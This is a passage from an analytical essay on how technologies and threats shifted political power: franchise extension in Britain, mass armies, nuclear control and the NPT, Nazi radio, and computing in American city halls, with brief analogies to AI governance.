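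These reversals are the best evidence for the theory. Russia's climate, coal and distances were the same in 1860 as in 1850, so they cannot explain why policy changed. But Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of the cases speculative. Nobody can measure how secure a ruler felt, so the reading risks the same circular reasoning as the legitimacy theory of Ottoman printing. Britain is an especially awkward case. The theory counts its aristocracy as secure, yet Acemoglu and Robinson argue elsewhere that fear of revolution made that aristocracy extend the vote. Both claims can be true if the aristocracy had little to lose by giving way. Lords could keep their rank while sharing Parliament with manufacturers, but a tsar who shared any power would no longer be an absolute ruler.

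### A promise that lasts as long as the threat

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) begin by asking why a rich elite would give the vote to poor people, who were likely to use it to tax the rich. The elite could instead have kept its power and handed out money whenever unrest became dangerous.

They answer that people have little reason to believe the elite will keep paying. Crowds are hard to organise, and the threat of revolt comes and goes. Once it passes, the elite can stop the payments. The vote is a more credible offer because it lets the majority set taxes even when revolt is unlikely.

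A simplified example shows when this matters. Suppose the elite offers the poor 10 a year, but everyone knows it will pay only in years when revolt threatens. Revolt threatens now, and in each later year it threatens again with probability q. People value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, a number called the discount factor. The promise is then worth

10 × (1 + 0.9 × q / 0.1)

The 1 stands for this year's payment, which is certain. If the elite always pays, all later years together are worth 0.9/0.1, or nine times one year's payment. Multiplying by q reduces this to the share people can expect. Suppose a successful revolt would be worth 50.

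If q is 0.1, the promise is worth 19 to the poor. Revolt is worth 50, so the elite has to offer the vote to prevent it. With the vote, the majority could award itself 10 every year, which is worth 100. If q is 0.9, the promise is worth 91, so the elite can keep its monopoly on power. It could cut the payment to about 5.5 and still match the value of revolt. The elite has to offer the vote only if q is below about 0.44.

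The poor are more likely to get the vote when they can threaten the elite only occasionally. If they can always do so, they can enforce the elite's promises without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the best organised workers' movement in Europe, got Otto von Bismarck's social insurance instead of democracy. The case only partly fits their model. All German men over 25 could vote for the national parliament after 1870, but that parliament could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled much of the rural vote. The model leaves out this combination of formal voting rights and little actual power because it treats a country as either democratic or not.

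The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back. If the elite can cancel it, granting the vote is not much better than promising money. France introduced votes for all men after the revolution of 1848, but a law of 1850 took the vote away from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon's coup followed in 1851.

The result is also sensitive to what the poor expect. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson's 2018 correction revised the first proposition of their original paper, which states when elites extend the vote. The simple example shows the sensitivity too. Suppose q is 0.1 and the poor expect to receive the vote the next time they threaten revolt. Taking 10 now and waiting is then worth about 57 to them, more than the 50 from revolt. The elite could therefore delay reform, but only while the poor still believed it would come.

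### Threshing machines and the election of 1831

In the late summer of 1830, farm labourers in Kent began breaking threshing machines, which separate grain from straw and had taken over much of their winter work. The protests spread across southern and eastern England under the name of a mythical avenger, Captain Swing. Rioters burned haystacks and extorted money and food from farmers and parsons. Few of the machines ran on steam, but they took work from farm labourers much as power looms took it from hand weavers.

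*Rage Against the Machines* (Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, 2020) uses newspaper advertisements for farm sales to locate threshing machines in use. Parishes with machines were much more likely to riot. Farmers might have bought machines in places that were already troubled, so the paper also uses the soil's suitability for wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful, as an instrument. Soil suitability also predicted unrest. Bad harvests and low wages angered the labourers too, but there is good evidence that machines contributed.

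The riots came just as Parliament took up electoral reform. At most 3 percent of the English population could vote. Dunwich, a medieval port that had largely fallen into the sea, elected two members of Parliament, while Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham had none of their own. In November 1830 Earl Grey formed a government of Whigs, the party that favoured moderate reform. In March 1831 its reform bill passed a crucial vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Grey then called an election, which became in effect a referendum on the bill.

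Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether voters near riots turned to reform. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. The voters were mostly tenant farmers and townspeople with something to lose, not the rioters themselves. Each additional riot was associated with a 0.47 percentage point increase in the share of seats won by reformers, after adjusting for earlier election results and local conditions.

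Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away had no clear effect, which suggests that voters reacted to what they saw for themselves. The riots also did not predict the result of the 1830 election, held before most of them took place, so rioting was probably not just more common in places that already liked the Whigs. The reformers' average share rose by 13.7 points between the two elections, from 42.9 to 56.6 percent, and Aidt and Franck attribute 5.2 of those points to the riots. They describe this as about half the gain, but it is closer to two-fifths.

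When they used travel time from Sevenoaks, where the riots began, as an instrument, their estimated effects were two to five times as large. In *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, Saiegh (2024) argues that these larger estimates come from assuming that every riot had the same effect everywhere. In the online appendix, Saiegh estimates that the riots gained the reformers roughly 23 to 30 seats. Each seat that changes sides shifts a majority by two votes, so even 30 fewer seats would have reduced the government's majority by 60. That majority averaged 96.5 in votes on reform. On these figures, the new House of Commons would have passed the bill without the riots.

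The vote of March 1831 was much closer. Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* examines how individual members voted and finds that petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more than violence in the cities, while rural riots had no detectable effect. Members also tended to support the bill if their own area stood to gain seats. Two switched votes would have defeated the bill, so any of these influences except the rural riots could have been decisive.

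Neither test covers the House of Lords, which rejected the bill in October 1831. Grey resigned in May 1832, and protests broke out in the industrial towns. The king then promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill if necessary, and the opposition gave way. Fear of disorder plausibly mattered most at this stage. Investors seem to have been afraid too. Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt, whose research Aidt and Franck summarise, found that the interest rate on British government bonds rose before the Act and fell after it passed.

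Acemoglu and Robinson quote Grey as saying that the purpose of reform was to prevent revolution. This popular piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a Passage in "Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?"*, found that the quotation joins remarks from two different occasions. Osborne also argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a sweeping change to the electoral system, such as votes for all men, rather than an uprising. The rest of the speech makes this reading plausible. Grey may have wanted moderate reform so that people would stop asking for more.

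The threat theory has some support beyond Britain. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with 75 percent higher odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries. News of a revolution can both frighten elites and spread democratic ideas, and the figure does not show which effect explains the association.

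### What the old elite kept

The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent, but did not give the vote to the labourers who had broken the machines. In November 1831 the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a radical newspaper, compared the bill to a rich man who owes twenty people a sovereign each, pays the five strongest in full and asks them to keep the other fifteen away. Fielding similarly argues in *The 'Great' Reform Act of 1832* that Parliament gave middle-class men the vote so that it would not have to give it to workers. Murkens, in *Unintended Democracy*, also argues that the reformers of 1832 and 1867 were trying to preserve some of their privileges, not to create a democracy.

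The 1832 Act may even have made the state better at repression. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh, 2023) argues that the Whigs' main aim was to limit the power of the Crown. English landowners had long opposed professional police because they feared that the monarch would control them. The Whigs put civilian spending under Parliament in 1831, reformed elections in 1832 and made town councils answerable to taxpayers in 1835. Taxpayers could then trust the authorities with a police force, and the 1835 law required towns to set one up. Cox and colleagues estimate that in 81 towns that did so at once, police costs raised total spending by about 30 percent. The 1832 Act also barred many poor voters who lived outside their boroughs, so the electorate shrank in a third of the surviving boroughs.

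This account fits the sequence of laws well. Fear of unrest may also have played a part, since riots made a police force more attractive. In either case, the landowners shared power with the middle class but kept most of the important positions. Sharing power also made further change easier. Aidt and Leon-Ablan, in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, found that areas which gained representation in 1832 later sent more petitions, partly because civic groups there became stronger.

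The second Reform Act, of 1867, is the best case for the view that politicians extended the vote to win elections. Carlisle recounts in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867* that a Liberal bill failed in 1866 and the Conservatives then passed their own, which gave the vote to large numbers of working-class men. Benjamin Disraeli, the Conservative leader in the Commons, had helped defeat the Liberal bill for going too far but ended up with a more radical one. The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb thought the Conservatives expected the new voters to reward them.

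Acemoglu and Robinson reply that this would have been a strange plan. The Act increased the electorate by 145 percent in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45 percent in the counties, where they were strong. The Conservatives lost the election of 1868. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that this does not prove the party never hoped to win, but the figures for towns and counties are stronger evidence. Timing also supports the threat theory. Lord John Russell proposed extending the vote several times in the 1850s, when the country was calm, but the Commons was not interested. Parliament acted after an economic slump, the founding of a mass reform league and riots in Hyde Park in 1866. Party rivalry still helps explain the form the Act took. The Conservatives expected reform eventually, preferred to write it themselves, and limited the transfer of seats from the counties to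 the towns.

### How long workers waited

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, almost a century before large numbers of British working men could vote. Most farm labourers and miners had to wait until 1884. In 1918, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men and to women over 30 who met a property test. It gave women the vote on the same terms as men in 1928.

Wages also lagged behind output. Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), compared estimates for 1780 to 1840 and found that output per worker rose by 46 percent but real wages by only about 12 percent. Many people therefore lived and died during the Industrial Revolution without benefiting much from it. In England and Wales, the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901.

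Acemoglu and Robinson attribute much of this fall in inequality to the vote. After 1867 governments passed labour laws that favoured workers and expanded state schooling. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. But pensions, health insurance and unemployment insurance came only between 1906 and 1914, after inequality had already fallen a long way. The growing number of skilled workers, which Acemoglu and Robinson also mention, was probably an important cause of the earlier decline. The data are also uncertain, and some historians dispute that inequality rose and fell so sharply. The vote seems to have helped workers keep and extend their gains, but it is unlikely to explain all of them.

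### Railways and mass armies

Even without riots, governments had a reason to share power, because they needed soldiers. Before railways, an army marched on foot and took much of its food from the surrounding country, so a very large force could starve if it stayed in one place. Trains could carry hundreds of thousands of men to a frontier within weeks and keep them supplied.

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage tested this with data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways significantly increased the size of armies. The French Revolution made little difference to the share of people under arms, although many historians treat it as the start of mass warfare because it called on the whole nation to fight. Armies shrank in the late twentieth century because missiles and guided bombs could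 deliver explosives accurately from a distance, which made large numbers of infantry less useful.

A ruler who needs millions of conscripts has to worry that they will desert, fight badly or turn their weapons on the government. Giving them a say may make them more willing to serve. Cox and colleagues describe a family of theories in which rulers who cannot finance a war or other project alone exchange votes for others' contributions. Sweden seems to fit. It introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one gun, one vote", and in 1909 it gave nearly all men the vote for one house of parliament. In Germany, army units revolted at the end of the First World War, and the monarchy collapsed within days.

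In general, groups gain power when rulers need something from them and cannot easily force them to provide it. This applies to peasants after the Black Death as well as to soldiers. Rulers' ability to use force matters as much as their needs. Nineteenth-century autocrats could often compel men to serve, or win them over with something less than the vote, such as schooling, pensions or national pride.

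Russia, for example, introduced general conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906, after a revolution. Prussia had one of the most effective conscript armies in Europe and kept a voting system that favoured the rich until 1918. Britain is an even larger problem for the theory, because it passed its first three Reform Acts while relying on a volunteer army and did not introduce conscription until 1916. The need for soldiers therefore cannot explain why Britain began to extend the vote, although it probably helped to bring about the reform of 1918, when millions of men had served and many of them still could not vote. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage measured the size of armies, not the rights of soldiers, so their results are better evidence that railways enlarged armies than that large armies widened the vote.

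Mass armies seem to have strengthened the case for democracy where workers and parties were already demanding it, especially where war had weakened the government. They did much less where rulers could still command obedience. When precision weapons later reduced the need for soldiers, Western democracies ended or suspended the draft but did not take away the vote. However, their governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, and sufficiently capable AI could reduce that need too.

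## Nuclear weapons from the American monopoly to the 1968 treaty

Railways made governments depend on millions of soldiers, but by 1945 a single aircraft could destroy a city. The atomic bomb mainly affected the order among states, which this section examines. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, dropped two on Japan in August, and was the only country with nuclear weapons for the next four years. During that time, American officials offered to hand the technology to an international body, and some generals and writers wanted to use force to stop the Soviet Union from acquiring it, but neither plan was carried out. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. A 1968 treaty recognised these five as nuclear powers and barred its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons.

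### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, had his deputy, Dean Acheson, work out a policy. Acheson's committee gave most of the work to a board under David Lilienthal, the chairman of a public power agency, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its main expert. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the resulting plan, which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

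The board thought inspection alone would fail. A country can refine uranium for power stations and later use the same plants to make bombs, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions. The board instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any government that ran such a plant itself would be breaking the rules, whatever its reasons. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so none would have a large advantage if the agreement collapsed.

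The United States would eventually have given up its bombs, its laboratory at Los Alamos, and the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the explosive material. The Soviet Union had no bombs to surrender, but would have had to end its weapons programme, admit foreign surveyors and let outsiders control its uranium.

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position. Baruch's speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but added that violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no great power could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal.

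| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who runs the dangerous plants** | International authority | International authority | National governments |
| **When the US gives up its bombs** | Late, on a timetable to be negotiated | Once the control system is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| **Punishment for violators** | Left open | Fixed penalties, with no veto | Set by each country's own laws, with the Security Council veto kept |

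The main dispute was over the order of steps, because each side wanted the other to take the greater risk first. A survey of Soviet mines and plants would have shown American planners where to aim their bombs, while the United States, if it destroyed its bombs first, would have had only a Soviet promise that no secret programme existed. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured Americans that if the plan broke down midway, they would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This made the plan easier to accept in Washington but gave the Soviet leader Joseph Stalin a good reason to refuse it.

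Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, saw the problem at the time. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the period for lessons for AI, quotes his comparison with a card game. Wallace said the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

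Baruch put more effort into fighting the veto, which probably mattered much less. If a great power broke the treaty by building bombs, the others could decide whether to go to war regardless of the voting rules. At the end of December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

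### Was international control ever possible?

Governments certainly considered international control, but it was a near miss only if they could also have achieved it. Some signs suggest they could. Byrnes had hoped to use the bomb as a bargaining tool, but turned to cooperation after finding that it did not help with the Soviets. In December 1945 the Soviets surprised him by readily agreeing to set up the UN commission.

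The Soviet position also moved a little during the talks. In November 1946, just after a Soviet scientific adviser warned that opposing all verification made the Soviet position look weak, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* summarises the cables from Stalin's files that show this approval. The concession was limited, because the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the talks as a debate in name only, in which neither side showed any inclination to change its position. Before Stalin's concession, the American ambassador in Moscow had called Gromyko's original plan disingenuous and inspection the basic issue (Smith, 1946, *The Ambassador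 in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*).

The evidence against a deal is stronger. Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep the weapon because their army was demobilising and could not have defended Europe without it.

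Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on historians such as Gregg Herken, David Holloway, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, conclude that failure had several causes, each of which would probably have been enough on its own. They emphasise the conflict between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet programme would also have exposed Soviet plants to attack and opened a closed dictatorship to foreigners. Truman chose Baruch largely to please Congress, and Baruch changed the plan partly out of vanity, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved it. They think success would have required a much more drastic change, such as military parity between the two powers or a Soviet leadership willing to accept junior status. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been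 more accommodating.

Zubok's suggestion complicates the verdict, because if so much depended on Stalin, one person's choice did matter. But an option is barely open if the person deciding is almost certain to reject it. Capoccia and Kelemen's formula for criticalness shows how much the result depends on the likelihood of rejection. Suppose the outcome is that governments keep their own nuclear weapons, and that its probability was 0.99 once the talks had failed. Suppose also that the juncture lasted a year and a half and that 80 years have passed since. If the probability never fell below 0.95 during the juncture, the score is about 0.16. If it fell to 0.7 at some point, the score is about seven times as high. Historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, but the evidence favours the lower score. International control was a serious proposal, but it was at best a very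 weak near miss.

### Why the monopoly did not last

The United States could also have tried to keep its monopoly by force. Generals such as Curtis LeMay favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for at least threatening one. But the monopoly was much weaker than it looked. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it had trouble assembling and delivering them. Soviet atomic plants were scattered, and American planners had too little information to choose targets. An attack would probably have started a general war, in which the Soviet army could have occupied Europe for a year or more.

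The United States also had political and moral reasons not to attack the Soviet Union while it had a monopoly. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack contrary to American principles. Many also believed that diplomacy and alliances could contain the Soviet Union. Officials might have felt more pressure to act if they had known how soon the monopoly would end. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

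Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science advisers, were more accurate when they warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years. The basic physics was public, although many Americans believed that a single "atomic secret" protected them. Groves himself supported releasing an official account of the project in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. The account's first edition mentioned an unexpected problem with the Hanford reactors. Groves cut the mention from the second edition, and Soviet readers noticed the omission.

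The Soviets learned more from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American project with the British team. Stalin had decided to copy the American process. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that theoretical knowledge alone might save a rival a year or so, or possibly no significant time. Fuchs also supplied practical details of the bomb's design, so espionage probably saved more time than that. But the Soviets still had to obtain uranium and build reactors and factories, and one historian estimates that their programme cost more than the American one. Espionage therefore probably had more effect on when the American monopoly ended than on whether it ended.

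### How the treaty made a technical lead permanent in law

By the 1960s the two superpowers shared an interest in keeping the bomb from spreading further. They negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Countries that first tested later cannot qualify, so India, which tested a device in 1974, lacks the legal status that China gained by testing in 1964.

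Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* stresses that these commitments depend on one another. But the bargain is lopsided, because inspectors check whether non-nuclear members keep their promise, while the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate has no deadline. Each of the five recognised nuclear powers can also block any amendment.

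The treaty initially ran for only 25 years, partly because several non-nuclear governments would not accept an unequal arrangement forever. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Non-nuclear members gave up the power to refuse renewal in exchange for a stronger review process and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Any member can still withdraw on three months' notice, but one that leaves alone may frighten its neighbours and face sanctions. Refusing to renew would have let many countries apply pressure together without any of them seeming to want a bomb.

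The treaty mostly reinforced the position of states that already ranked highest. The five recognised nuclear powers gained most from it, and the UN Charter, signed in June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, had already given the same five countries permanent seats on the Security Council. The Communist government in Beijing is a partial exception, because it took over China's seat only in 1971, seven years after its first test. Other countries also benefited from the treaty, since a government that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours do the same.

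India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the 1968 treaty. North Korea did, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty doesn't recognize any of the four as a nuclear-weapon state, but they still have the power that their weapons give them.

The treaty has 190 members (Wan, 2026, *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*). NTI's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and the wider system around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. That is probably too generous, because bombs are expensive and the superpowers also protected and pressured their allies. But inspections helped governments trust that their neighbours were not secretly arming, so the treaty surely deserves some of the credit.

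### The treaty in 2026

Members normally meet every five years to review the treaty. The conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed text. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, Iran, and sees the same pattern in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) agrees that Iran was the main cause but suggests the talks might have failed for another reason anyway. Russia objected to text on North Korea's weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers forced the removal of language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations.

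The broader explanation is more convincing, because the nuclear powers' resistance to disarmament did not depend on Iran. New START, the last agreement that limited American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February with nothing to replace it. Sethi and Samudra (2026) note that France's president announced nuclear cooperation with eight European partners less than two months before the conference. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

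Because the treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995, a failed conference does not end it. It can stay in force for decades even as its members lose faith in the bargain behind it. But the extension does not fully lock the treaty in, because a few withdrawals by countries with advanced nuclear industries could persuade their rivals to follow.

### Why software is harder to count

The American lead in nuclear weapons did not produce lasting dominance, because the United States could not stop a determined rival by any means it was willing to use. A more durable hierarchy came later, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Although they were enemies, both preferred to keep the number of nuclear powers small.

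Their agreement could work partly because nuclear weapons are hard to build and fairly easy to detect. A country needs uranium or plutonium and large plants to process the material, and other governments can detect test explosions from far away. Software is much easier to copy and hide. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI also has far more economic uses, that private companies lead its development, and that controlling its supply chain would disrupt more of the economy.

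The compute needed to train and run advanced AI is closer to uranium, since chips and data centres are expensive, physical and could be counted by inspectors. But the same data centre can run a shop's website or help plan a cyberattack, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Lilienthal's board faced a similar problem with reactors, so it wanted an international authority to run the dangerous plants, not just inspect them.

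More nuclear warheads also add little once a country can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker, so a weaker power can be fairly safe without matching a stronger one. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage. If there is no such point, countries that are behind have less reason to accept a fixed ranking, and those ahead have less reason to stop developing more capable AI.

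## Radio in Germany and computers in American city governments

Few countries could build an atomic bomb, but radio and computers spread quickly once they were on sale. By 1976, more than 90 percent of American cities with over 50,000 people used computers. How such technologies affect power depends more on who controls them than on who has them, and researchers have measured this unusually well in two cases. German radio hurt the Nazis while the democratic Weimar government controlled it, but helped them once Hitler was chancellor. Computers in American city halls tended to strengthen officials who were already powerful.

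### Two changes of programme

German broadcasting began in 1923 and 1924, when the state postal company and private investors set up nine regional stations. They offered concerts, plays, lectures and sport, and almost no politics. In 1929 nationalists organised a referendum on renouncing the Treaty of Versailles, and the government responded by adding political news slanted in its favour. It kept the Nazis and the Communists off the air but let other parties on. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, he gained control of the stations, five weeks before the last election in which other parties could compete.

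In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used these changes to measure the effect of radio on votes. They estimated how well each locality could receive the broadcasts instead of comparing radio owners with non-owners, because poor workers seldom owned a radio and may have voted differently anyway. To do this, they entered the position and power of every transmitter into an engineering model of how terrain weakens radio waves. Two similar towns could get very different reception because a hill stood between one of them and the transmitter. For 1931 to 1933, they also had local figures on the number of radio subscribers.

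Adena and colleagues then looked at how the Nazi vote changed from one election to the next. Where people could receive the radio, the Nazis gained less in September 1930 and more in March 1933 than elsewhere. The researchers used these differences to estimate how the party would have done without radio in each campaign.

| Election | Who controlled the radio | Nazi share of the vote | Estimated share without radio |
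|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The change of direction is the strongest part of the evidence. If towns with good reception were richer, and richer towns disliked the Nazis, that could explain why the party gained less there in 1930, but not why it gained more there in 1933. As expected, radio also had no effect on outcomes from before the stations began to broadcast political news. But in January 1933 the Nazis gained control of the police as well as radio. If they intimidated voters more effectively near the transmitters, some of the effects of terror would appear in the comparison as effects of radio. Adena and colleagues tested for hidden differences between localities and concluded that these were unlikely to explain their results.

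### How much the broadcasts mattered

Hostile radio slowed the Nazis, but their share of the vote still rose sevenfold between 1928, when they won 2.6 percent, and 1930. Adena and colleagues still think the difference could have mattered. With 22.3 percent, the Nazis would have been close behind the Social Democrats, who won 24.5 percent, and might have had more say over the choice of chancellor as early as 1930.

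In the 1933 election, radio accounted for about a quarter of the 10.8 points that the Nazis had gained since the previous November. They would still have been the largest party without it. Together with their nationalist allies, who won 8 percent, they had a majority of just under 52 percent. Without radio, the two parties would have had about 49 percent, assuming that the lost votes went to other parties. Losing the majority probably would not have saved the republic, because Hitler was already in office, the police had arrested the Communist leaders, and an emergency decree had suspended most civil liberties.

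Radio helped the Nazis turn Hitler's appointment as chancellor into a dictatorship, but it did not help them get him appointed. The propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, claimed in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio, but the dozen or so men who made Hitler chancellor did so before the party could use it. The Weimar government had put political news on the air to defend itself, and its control of the stations passed to Hitler along with its other powers.

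### Listeners who disagreed

Elections under the dictatorship reveal little about what people thought, so for later years Adena and colleagues instead counted antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and Jews deported to concentration camps before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them. Both numbers were higher where Nazi radio came in clearly.

The effect was strongest in places with a long history of antisemitism, such as towns where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death. In places with a sizeable Jewish community but no such history, radio reduced both deportations and letters. This suggests that the broadcasts worked at least partly by persuasion. If they had only told people that nobody would punish them for persecuting Jews, they might have had no effect in some towns, but they should not have reduced persecution anywhere. The reductions also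 mean that control over broadcasts does not guarantee control over listeners' beliefs.

Radio seems to have helped Stalin's government more directly. Gehlbach, in *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union*, quotes the abstract of a working paper by Sultan Mehmood, Yaroslav Prokhorskoy and Hans-Joachim Voth, which covers Soviet counties from 1920 to 1940. An increase of one standard deviation in signal strength, roughly the typical gap between a county and the average, was associated with about 40 percent more political arrests and a 20 percent increase in the share of arrested people whom the state executed. Stalin's government faced no competitive elections, so radio there reinforced the power its rulers already held.

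### Five predictions about city computers

In the 1970s, American cities used computers mainly for accounts, payrolls, tax collection and police records. Reformers had long wanted to run cities more like businesses, and some saw the computer as the next step. Critics suspected that whoever controlled the machines would use them to get their own way. In *The interests served by technological reform*, Kraemer and Dutton (1979) tested five predictions about who would gain influence inside city government.

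| Prediction | Who should gain | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Bureaucratic politics** | Professional managers | They can monitor their subordinates and find data to support their advice |
| **Technocratic politics** | Planners trained in computer analysis | Only they understand the systems |
| **Old-style politics** | Elected mayors and councils | They have legal authority over the city and can use the data to win votes |
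| **Pluralistic politics** | All of these groups | Each has some say over how the city uses computers |
| **Reinforcement politics** | Whoever already controls the city's government | They choose the systems that suit them and ignore the rest |

The data are from 1976 and cover 42 cities with more than 50,000 people, all of which already had computers. Managers, mayors, council members, planners and their staff filled in questionnaires. Six investigators, including Kraemer and Dutton, spent an average of three person-weeks in each city. They interviewed officials, searched records and wrote a history of computing in each city. From these histories they judged whether computing had raised, lowered or not affected the influence of each kind of official.

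They judged that some official's influence had changed in about 80 percent of the cities. Managers and planners each gained influence in about 27 percent, mayors in 19 percent, and the heads of city departments in 18 percent. Councils did worst, gaining in 5 percent and losing in 20 percent. The changes were mostly small, partly because officials did not use computers much. For example, cities kept data banks on their population and economy, but any given kind of official used them routinely in only about one city in ten.

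These figures don't favour managers, planners or politicians enough to support any of the first three predictions. Every group gained influence somewhere, which looks like good evidence for pluralism, but the averages hide the fact that different officials gained it in different cities. If the groups had shared the gains, the mayor and the planners would tend to gain influence in the same cities as the manager. Kraemer and Dutton found no such tendency, even though cities where one kind of official used computers heavily were also cities where the others did.

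The form of government helped to explain who gained influence from computing. Computing tended to favour the mayor in strong-mayor cities, where an elected mayor runs the administration, and the manager in council-manager cities, where the elected council hires a professional to run it. In large cities, where departments had more independence, influence moved from the top manager towards planners and departments. Kraemer and Dutton concluded that reinforcement politics fitted the evidence best. They saw computing as malleable but not neutral, because it usually served the people who already ran the city.

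### How far to trust the ratings

Kraemer and Dutton themselves listed several weaknesses in their study. They observed each city at only one point in time, although shifts of power take years. Power is also hard to define and measure, and their results depend on the investigators' judgement. An investigator who knew a city had a strong mayor might have been more inclined to believe the mayor had gained power. With only 42 cities in the sample, 27 percent is about eleven cities and 5 percent is two.

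Kraemer and Dutton defined a power shift as one person gaining effectiveness at another's expense, yet they found officials gaining influence in 54 percent of the cities and losing it in only 27 percent. Perhaps some of the losers were junior employees or members of the public, whom the researchers did not rate. They acknowledged that they could conclude little from the study about the power of city governments over residents.

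The councils also fit the theory poorly. A council that hires a manager can usually dismiss that manager, so it has more formal power. But the manager directed the staff and saw the reports, and computers made both advantages more valuable. Computers seem to have reinforced actual power rather than formal power here. This reading risks the same circularity as the theories about Ottoman printing and Russian railways, but Kraemer and Dutton mostly avoided it, because anyone can look up a city's size and form of government without knowing who won.

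Their conclusion also matched other research of the time. They cite Alan Westin's case studies of federal, state and local agencies, which found no sign that computer specialists were displacing traditional managers. Hoffman's study of Soviet computing concluded that the Communist leadership would use information technology to pursue its existing goals. Local computer systems also resembled the governments that bought them, with fragmented systems in the United States and centralised ones in Germany and Scandinavia.

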